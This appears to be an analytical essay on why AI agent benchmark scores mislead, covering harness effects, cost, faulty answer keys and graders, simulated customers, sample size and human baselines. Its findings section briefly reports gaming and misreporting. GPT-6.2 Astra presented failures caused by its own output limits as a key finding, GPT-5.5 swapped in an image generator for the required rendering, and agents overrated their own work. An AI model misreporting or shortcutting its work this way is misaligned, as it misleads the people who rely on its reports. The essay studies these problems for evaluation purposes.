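| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. His post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's verified results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2.

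Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points when both use the standard setup, but Astra's headline score of 100%, from an adapted setup, would put it ahead. The improvement between the two versions of Astra also barely shows up in the adapted setup, because the earlier version had already scored 99.9%.

The standard setup is better for comparing models because it holds the harness constant, though that harness may suit some models more than others. The adapted setup is closer to what customers get when the same company supplies the model and the harness. Even on the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, so most of Astra's progress on this test didn't depend on the adapted harness.

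The gap was even larger on τ-bench. *TAU-bench Airline* lists o4-mini at high effort twice, at 56% and 18%. The leaderboard ranks pairs of harness and model, so the harness presumably accounts for most of the difference. The weaker run also cost more, at $20.57 for the 50 tasks compared with $11.36. Similar gaps appear for o3 (54% and 20%) and DeepSeek V3 (44% and 18%), so a poor harness can offset more than a year of progress in models.

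Adding parts to a harness can also lower an agent's scores. Saeidi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each action proposed by an agent built on Qwen3-32B. The agent's average success rate fell from 31.7% to 22.8%, because GPT-4.1 flagged problems in about two thirds of the correct actions, which led the agent to revise them needlessly. Their own four-billion-parameter critic flagged fewer than one in five correct actions. With this critic, average success was 31.8%, almost the same as with no critic, but the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 15.9%.

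### What a task costs

Scores have sometimes risen with little increase in cost. In 2024, the gpt-4o agent cost 38 cents per τ-bench retail task. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 40 cents, and its success rate was 11 points higher. Cost per task varied far more between models than over that year. On the same *TAU-bench Retail* page, GPT-4.5 cost almost $10 per task and scored slightly lower than Claude, at 70.4%.

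A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses about a third as many tokens in OpenAI's coding harness. Artificial Analysis found that the two models therefore cost about the same per coding task, and that Astra scored two points higher.

During 2026, developers also cut the price of a given level of ability. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It beat the company's Claude Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks, although Fable 5.1 was only weeks old and cost 2.5 times as much per token (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic said a typical workload would cost about 40% less than with Opus 5.

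Agents benefit especially from another price cut in the same release. An agent rereads its context at every step, and providers charge less for text they have already processed and stored. Anthropic lowered this charge from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. For an agent that rereads 50,000 stored tokens at each of 100 steps, or five million in total, the cost of rereading falls from $2.50 to $1.00.

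Switching tools can save more money than switching models. Artificial Analysis tested agents on 25 long banking tasks and found that letting them edit files with code instead of a browser cut costs by about 90% for GPT-6 Luna and 80% for GPT-6.1 Terra. A cheaper model can also do as well as a more expensive one when the work is easy enough. Terra matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the browser-based office tasks at about a seventeenth of the cost.

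Longer tasks raise costs. If every step adds the same amount of text to the context and the harness never removes any, the total amount an agent reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 30 steps, the average on the original OSWorld, to 300 would multiply that total by almost 100. Storing and trimming the context reduce the cost, but completing more of these long tasks is still expensive. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with about 13% for GPT-5.5, but used more than five times as many tokens.

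## Errors in tasks, graders and simulated users

When researchers at Amazon corrected τ-bench's airline tasks in 2025, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. A meaningful score requires correct tasks, a grader that recognises a good result, a simulated customer that behaves like a real one, and enough tasks to average out luck. Some errors lower scores and others raise them, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

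### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key usually penalizes agents that do the task correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what any other upcoming flights cost. Two other reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent reported $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the required state. But the key required the string "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel. The agent therefore failed the whole task, although it would have passed if it had reported the wrong total.

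Cuadron and colleagues, the Amazon team, reviewed every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench and found answer keys that violated the benchmark's rules. One retail key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. One airline key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and the customer wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail.

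They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. One customer is told to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. Vague instructions lower scores and make them more erratic.

Not every fault on the team's list would have lowered an agent's score. One correction removes some flight searches and a calculation from the key, but these steps don't change the database, so an agent would not have failed under the original key for skipping them.

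### Good results that the grader rejects

Some answer keys include one correct result but omit others that are equally good. The answer key for one airline task accepted a new booking with no checked bags but not the same booking with three free ones. The corrected version accepts both. Such errors also lower scores, and they can penalise a capable agent for finding a solution the task's author didn't think of.

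*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often graders wrongly fail agents that operate websites and desktop software. The researchers sampled 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models from different companies reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. For the 46 attempts that people did not label, the researchers relied on the two models' shared judgment.

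Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these, the agent did the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Good result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
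| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, a search for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a test to block bots. WorkArena's checks of database records produced no wrong verdicts in the 24 attempts reviewed, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate above 10%.

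The 15.3% is a share of failures, so its effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. If graders are wrong about 10.7% of the attempts they fail (16 of 150), correct grading would raise a reported score of 60% to about 64%, and one of 20% to about 29%.

For a strong agent, however, errors can cause a much larger share of the failures. If five tasks in 100 are broken, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, but half the failures of an agent that fails ten. Errors that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore determine the ranking once scores are high.

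### Passing without doing the work

Dong and colleagues audited only failed attempts, so they couldn't find attempts that passed when they should have failed. Vaghasiya and colleagues found some in τ²-bench. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The required end state was an unchanged database, so the agent passed.

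According to Cuadron and colleagues, three of the original airline answer keys listed no actions, although the agent should have cancelled a reservation in one task, changed flights in another and made a new booking in the third. An agent that did nothing would therefore have matched the required database, while one that did the work would not.

Errors like these raise the scores of weak or passive agents. Benchmark designers can estimate this effect by running an agent that never changes anything and counting the tasks it passes.

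Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed both passes and failures in four sets of tool-calling tests. Three experts spent a total of 89 hours reading each attempt in full and deciding whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of 496 cases (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Attempts reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and message checks | 112 | 9.8% |
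| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | Call and state comparison | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 30.5% |

On τ²-bench, eight of the eleven wrong verdicts were unfair failures and three were undeserved passes. Correcting them all would raise the agent's score by five tasks in 112, or about 4.5 percentage points. This change is smaller than the error rate because the two kinds of error partly offset each other, but each error still misleads developers about a task.

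On the Berkeley leaderboard, some attempts failed because of a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The audit tested only one agent per benchmark, so the error rates could differ for other agents. The researchers were also introducing their own benchmark, which gave them some incentive to find fault with existing ones.

The audit also shows how much a language model's grading can vary. LiveMCPBench generates new grading criteria each time it runs. Over 23 runs with the same agent and the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs picked at random would typically differ by about six points. Some of that variation comes from the agent, because the researchers reran the whole test instead of regrading the same attempts.

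### Leaked test examples

An agent can also score well because it has been given the answers. On 8 December 2025, Princeton's researchers removed a set of τ-bench results from their leaderboard, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. The harness that produced those results put worked examples in the model's prompt, including tasks from the test.

Leaks raise scores and are hard to detect from the scores alone. In this case the examples were in a file anyone could inspect, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer's training data contains public test tasks. Dong and colleagues also warn that an agent with web access may find a benchmark's answers during the test.

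Keeping the tasks private, as Artificial Analysis does with its AutomationBench workflows, makes leaks less likely but also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys. Amazon's researchers could find the faults in τ-bench because its tasks were public.

### Mistakes by the simulated customer

Barres and colleagues checked how well the simulated customer in τ²-bench followed its instructions. gpt-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and two people reviewed each conversation.

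| Domain | Conversations | With an error that blocked the task | With a harmless error | Total with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

In one retail conversation, the agent asked for final confirmation before changing an order. The customer agreed but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the change. In an airline conversation, the customer should have asked for a human when a flight was unavailable, but told the agent to look for other flights.

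Errors that block a task lower scores, possibly by a lot. In the same paper, gpt-4.1 failed about 26% of retail attempts and 44% of airline attempts. If the reviewed conversations were typical and every blocking error led to a failure, the customer caused nearly half of the retail failures and about 30% of the airline ones. The original τ-bench paper, from 2024, attributed only 2% to 4% of airline failures to the customer. The two studies used different models and different definitions of an error, so the true share is uncertain.

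Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the customer's simulated phone. A customer that can read the signal strength from the phone has less need to make it up. In all eight telecom errors, the customer ended the conversation before the agent had transferred it to a human. Blocking errors occurred in six retail conversations and three telecom conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

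### Real people in place of the simulator

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be easier to deal with than a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 of the original τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, using the same GPT-5.2-based agent throughout.

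The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. Unrealistic simulated customers can therefore raise a score by as much as 14 points, even though their outright mistakes lower it.

People wrote more tersely than the simulators and volunteered less information. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. A person might open with a first name and a request for help with a return, while a simulator often supplied a full name, email address and order number at once. People also complained more directly. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or play characters than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

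The participants were also playing a role, working from written descriptions. They may forget a preference that the customer is supposed to have, and the agent then fails because it leaves the database in the wrong state. Part of the 14-point gap could come from such mistakes. The study also tested only one agent with real people, so it doesn't show whether human customers would change the ranking of agents.

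Participants also judged whether the task had succeeded, and their judgments had almost no connection with the official reward. They rated 70.6% of the officially failed conversations as successful, and 33% of the officially successful ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. These disagreements cover nearly half of all conversations.

Neither verdict is reliable by itself. A customer can't tell whether the agent charged the wrong gift card, and may be unhappy with a refusal that the policy required. The database doesn't record whether the customer understood what had happened. The participants' answers therefore aren't the true success rate, but a company can't infer its customers' experience from τ-bench's reward.

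Telling simulators to act like people doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking the main conclusions on a smaller set of tasks with real people.

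### Emotional customers

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated customers emotions such as frustration, dread and relief, and varies their politeness, urgency and trust. Its 580 tasks cover ten domains, including airline, banking and telehealth. The emotion affects how customers express themselves but not their goal. A customer who loses patience, for example because the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions, can end the conversation, and the attempt then fails.

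The researchers ran the tests with two different models as the customer, and the choice of model changed which agent came first. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the best agent, succeeding in 55.9% of attempts, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 51.9%. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, GLM-5.3 came first with 78.6%, almost 27 points higher than its score with Qwen3-235B.

GLM-5.3 may have had an advantage with a simulated customer from its own family of models. An agent from another family also scored higher, though it gained less. A small agent trained from Qwen3-8B rose from 38.1% to 54.7% with the same change of customer.

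Singh and colleagues describe agents as fragile when customers are emotional. But the headline scores include no results for calm customers on the same tasks, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from emotion. The scores do show that a result with a simulated customer means little unless the report names the model that played the customer.

The simulated customers seem to have rarely invented or misstated facts. The researchers confirmed only 124 messages with such errors in 6,961 failed attempts, though a language model made the final decision on these cases and the count leaves out other mistakes, such as hanging up too early. A program had generated and checked the 580 tasks, but when people reviewed them all, they found 101 that needed correcting.

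### Repairs and their effect on scores

Cuadron and colleagues published their corrected tasks as τ-Bench Verified (Sierra calls the set τ²-Bench Verified). They replaced wrong keys, allowed for more than one valid result and filled in missing details. They then tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
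| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the original airline tasks, the three models scored within six points of one another, and GPT-5 was last. Correcting the faults in the tasks moved GPT-5 to first and widened the gap between the best and worst models to about 20 points.

If wrong answer keys really limited airline scores to 70%, they could explain at most 30 points of GPT-5's 33.6-point gain. The clearer instructions probably account for some of the rest. They make the grading fairer, but they may also make the simulated customer easier to serve than a real one, who often forgets to say which card to use.

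Princeton researchers removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. The best agent succeeds in 58.8% of attempts on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which uses all 50 tasks. The researchers report a best score of 83.1% on the 26 tasks without known faults.

For τ³-bench, released in March 2026, Sierra used Amazon's audit and corrections from others, including Anthropic. According to its software page, the benchmark includes more than 75 fixes. These remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions, correct impossible requirements and add directions for what the customer should do if the first choice isn't available. Scores from before and after the fixes aren't strictly comparable, even for domains with the same name.

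Terminal-Bench (2026) reports similar repairs in version 2.1, which changed 28 tasks. Some had broken because outside software had changed or because the test machine had too few resources. After the changes, agents solved several tasks that none had solved before, and no task remains unsolved. A task that every model fails may therefore be broken rather than too hard for agents.

Repairs of this kind probably correct unfair failures more thoroughly than undeserved passes, because developers have a strong reason to investigate tasks their own model fails and report faulty answer keys, but much less reason to investigate tasks it passes. If that is right, scores on corrected benchmarks will tend to be somewhat too high.

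### How little fifty tasks can show

Even a benchmark with no faults gives an imprecise score if it has few tasks. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, and it passed 29, or 58%. If the tasks are a random sample of similar airline requests, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 0.070

or seven percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) in each direction, so it runs from roughly 44% to 72%. Narrowing it to three points either side would take about 1,040 tasks.

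Running each task more than once reduces the uncertainty in an agent's score only if its results vary between attempts. If GPT-5 had a 58% chance of success on every task, four attempts at each would halve the standard error to 3.5 points. If it always passed the same 29 tasks and always failed the other 21, extra attempts would not reduce the standard error, because all the uncertainty would come from the choice of tasks. Real agents fall between these two cases. GPT-5 scores 62.5% on Sierra's leaderboard for these tasks, with four attempts at each, which is well within the interval from the single run.

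Removing faulty tasks makes this problem worse. With one attempt at each of 26 tasks, a score of 83% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 93%, using the Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula for small samples and high scores. Princeton's five attempts per task narrow the interval somewhat but can't make up for having so few tasks.

Sampling error tends to raise the top score on a leaderboard, even though it doesn't favour any particular agent, because whichever agent comes first has probably benefited from luck as well as ability. It also makes small leads hard to interpret. On *TAU-bench Airline*, for example, o4-mini scores 56% and GPT-5 scores 48%, a difference of four tasks out of 50.

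Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks on which their results differ help show which is better. In the best case for o4-mini, it passed four tasks that GPT-5 failed, and GPT-5 passed none that o4-mini failed. If the models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. An eight-point lead from a single run of 50 tasks is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even if every key is correct.

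## How agents compare with people

Comparing an agent with people adds another source of error, because the human score depends on who took the test and under what conditions. An agent that outscores students on software they have never used may still do worse than someone who uses that software every day.

### What a fair human baseline needs

A human baseline should use the people who would otherwise do the work. For a customer-service test, these are trained representatives who have had time to learn the company's policy. They also need an interface made for people, because most shops don't make staff type a ten-digit item number for every return. Pay can also affect the results, since a flat fee per task rewards speed over care. METR asks the professionals it times to finish as quickly as they can, so its data are better suited to measuring how long tasks take than how reliable people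 can be.

Repeated attempts are harder to test in people, because they remember earlier attempts at a task, while an agent can start fresh each time. Testers could instead give the task to eight different people, but the results would also reflect differences in skill. Testing eight people may still be the right measure for a company, since its customers don't choose who answers. If every representative handled 95% of requests correctly and all requests were equally hard, eight representatives would all get the same request right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The gap between an agent's low pass^8 and a real team's would therefore be smaller than the gap between the agent's and a perfect score.

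### Human scores on GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld

Three well-known benchmarks came with human scores, which were far above those of the best agents at the time:

| Benchmark | Who the people were | Human score | Best agent at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Annotators checking the questions | 92% | 15% |
| WebArena | Five computer science graduate students | 78.2% | 14.4% |
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the tasks | 72.4% | 12.2% |

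GAIA's human score comes from its quality checks. New annotators answered each question, and Mialon and colleagues repaired or dropped questions on which the answers differed for reasons other than a simple slip. This removes questions that confuse people, which biases the human score upward.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave students one task from each of the 170 templates in the WebArena benchmark. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request (for instance, giving a travel distance instead of a travel time) or leaving the answer or the task incomplete, which are mistakes agents also make.

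OSWorld's students had basic computer skills but hadn't used the particular software before. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, eleven points above the students' score. But the students took the original version, and flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of their failures. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that studies AI progress, found that OSWorld's tasks are simple and that success often depends on how one interprets ambiguous instructions. Developers can learn from repeated testing which interpretation the grader accepts, but a student who attempts each task once cannot. I therefore think this lead is good evidence that agents can operate ordinary desktop software, but weak evidence that they do so better than an experienced office worker.

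### Why 100% isn't the human level on τ-bench

No version of τ-bench appears to have a published human score. The 451 people in the study of simulated customers played the customer, not the representative. The closest to a human result is from τ-Emotion-Bench, where Singh and colleagues had a person act as the agent on selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial. The person completed them, which shows that those tasks are possible, but a success rate can't be calculated from a handful of selected successes.

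Even a human representative who followed the policy perfectly would score below 100%, although tasks such as returning a water bottle are routine, because some tasks have wrong answer keys. The Amazon team estimates that these errors limited scores on the original airline tasks to about 70%. A representative who told Mei Davis she would save "about $42" would also fail. Yao and colleagues tuned the instructions with an agent rather than a person, so they had little chance to find wording that would confuse a person doing the same job.

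An employee who always asked for confirmation before a return would get no credit for it. Claude Opus 4.6's 99.3% score in telecom could therefore be higher than trained staff would get, even if the agent is worse at the job.

### GDPval: one piece of work at a time

OpenAI's GDPval, announced in September 2025, grades models by comparing their work with that of professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from nine major US industries, developed with professionals who average 14 years' experience, according to Artificial Analysis. The model produces a document, spreadsheet, diagram or set of slides, and experts in the occupation compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which.

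The first results covered 220 tasks in 44 occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of its comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In later results, the best model won or drew roughly 74%.

Because these figures count draws in the model's favour, 50% isn't quite parity. If a share t of comparisons are draws, two equally good experts would each win or draw

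50% + t/2

of the time. A score of 74% is therefore above parity unless draws make up 48% or more of the comparisons. On tasks of this kind, the best models seem to produce work that experts like at least as much as another expert's.

Appearance may explain some of that preference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain text, compared with 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations. GPT-5 also did worse on plain text (22%) than on spreadsheets (36%). OpenAI gave no reason for these differences. Attractive formatting could have influenced the reviewers, but the tasks also differ between formats, so the figures don't show whether it did.

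In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval's choice of occupations. They argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design. This selection makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but it would give a poor estimate of how much of the economy's work agents can do.

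Artificial Analysis tests newer models on GDPval-AA, an adapted version of GDPval that ranks them by Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra scored nine points higher on AutomationBench-AA. A 45-point deficit corresponds to winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra also took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. It may have stopped too early, but the turn counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

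### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Each GDPval task ends with one deliverable. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accept that such tests show how much AI could help people with their work, but argue that they can't show whether AI could complete a project from start to finish. To test this, the team from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours, and bought samples of their past work. After filtering, the team kept 240 of 550 projects.

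Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. In one, the agent must redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone, then deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

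| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, from six projects to about 38. Better models and a much stronger test setup both contributed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Nobody has published results for the older models under these conditions, so the effects of the models and the setup can't be separated. The July results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may score higher.

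The choice of projects also matters. The index includes much more design, video and architecture work than earlier agent benchmarks, which concentrate on software, research and writing, where models are stronger. It also leaves out work that needs contact with a client, which excludes customer service, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The index therefore can't be used to check whether τ-bench scores carry over to real service jobs.

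The human level here is also probably well below 100%, though still several times higher than Fable 5's 15.8%. The standard is one freelancer's finished work, and the team discarded projects where that work wasn't good enough. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce something worse. By the same reasoning as for GDPval, an equally skilled freelancer would match or beat the first one on 50% of projects plus half the share of draws.

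Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Almost all the work failed at launch, so agreement would be high even by chance, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. The failures were also often obvious enough to need little expert judgement. In the launch results, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor or childlike quality, 35.7% were incomplete (a truncated video, for example) and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects had more than one of these problems.

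### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested agents on the work of its own staff, whose standards it knows well. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Epoch's index of benchmark results does not reflect this 17-point difference, since the two models are roughly level at the top of it.

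Epoch graded the work by hand. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level it would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

An earlier round in October covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

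Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this result does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The items the models met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the results if an employee had submitted it. The same caution applies to Fable 5.2's 82%. An agent with an independent 82% chance of meeting each item on a ten-item task would meet all ten only about 14% of the time, so it could average 82% without completing any tasks.

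In one of its pilot experiments, Astra tested other models but limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its code may have worked as written, and a grader that checked only whether the experiment ran would have passed it.

Epoch's study covers a few tasks at one organisation, and a rubric written by the people who do a job will reflect their habits as well as the job's needs. But the study tests whether the person receiving the work could use it without fixing it first, which the larger benchmarks mostly do not.

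### Why high scores don't carry over

Missing context, the usual explanation, can explain some of the failures at Epoch but not much of the failure on the Remote Labor Index. An OSWorld instruction and the files on the virtual machine normally contain what the agent needs. At Epoch, the models had to gather context for themselves, while an employee who designs a chart also knows who reads Epoch's articles and what the article is meant to show. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers supplied the brief and files they had worked from, and the researchers followed up when something was missing.

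Unstated standards probably matter more there. Fable 5's engagement ring looked far better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs that hold the stone were crude. A jeweller wouldn't think to ask for well-made prongs in a brief. At Epoch, Fable 5.1 received many examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally better at clearly defined work such as coding than at picking up patterns from examples.

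Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that a program can grade, and tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to train agents on. Benchmarks and training therefore both favour tasks with written standards. Agents can exceed the human score on these tasks without getting better at noticing what a client would dislike.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents overestimated the quality of their own output, so it added the critic. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a 3D model of a bathroom that was obviously malformed to anyone who opened the file. The agent was supposed to make an attractive picture from the model, but it used an image generator instead.

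Automated judges often miss such things too. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the files in real applications and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it accepted far too much:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two of them. But on these figures, more than half of the work it accepted from either model would have disappointed a client.

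Learning over weeks is the hardest difference to measure because none of these tests lasts that long. An employee whose first chart comes back with corrections will probably need fewer a month later. An agent starts each new task with the same model and whatever notes its harness has kept, and those notes may not help much if the agent is poor at inferring a style from finished examples. Freelancers on one-off commissions also have little time to learn about a client, so this difference can't explain agents' low scores on the Remote Labor Index, except to the extent that freelancers bring years of practice to every job.

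### Speed, cost and human error

Agents' clearest advantages over people are speed and cost, which quality scores don't measure. According to Artificial Analysis's account of GDPval, models are about 100 times faster than experts on some tasks, at a fraction of the cost. That comparison excludes the time someone spends checking the result. The speed advantage is smaller but still substantial on longer computer work. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, where a skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours, though Astra doesn't complete every task.

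People don't necessarily keep their lead over agents on long projects. Agents' success rates fell as tasks got longer on METR's mostly technical tasks, but not on the Remote Labor Index, where length was measured by the freelancer's working time. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. An employer who gave the long jobs to people and the short ones to agents would therefore misassign some of each.

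Whether agents are cheaper depends on how easily someone can tell good work from bad. Suppose Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project. With about 38 acceptable results from 240 attempts, each would cost roughly $950, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. The true figure is lower, because most projects finished within the budget. But Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings leaves out failed attempts altogether. For each project, it takes the cheapest method that succeeded:

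saving = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

If every agent fails, the formula counts only the freelancer's fee, so it gives the saving for a client who knows beforehand which projects an agent can do. A client who has to find out by trying also pays for the failed attempts and the time spent inspecting them.

Parallel attempts help when the results are quick to check. A client can pick a favourite from ten versions of a logo at a glance, but would have to check every measurement in ten versions of a floor plan.

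People's mistakes also weaken the case for a large gap. Students failed more than a fifth of WebArena's tasks and more than a quarter of OSWorld's, and METR's professionals succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. None of these people were doing their usual job with their usual tools, so the figures don't show how often people make errors at work. For customer service, the right comparison would be how often trained staff get refunds and bookings wrong, measured with the same checks used for agents. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an agent that fails one τ-bench task in five is worse than the people it would replace, or by how much.

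Epoch's result has a similar weakness. Employees' first drafts need corrections too, and an average of 82% might look better beside them. The list of tasks also changes as models improve. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, models will keep falling short of the standard on the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the work.

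## What the gap means for deploying agents

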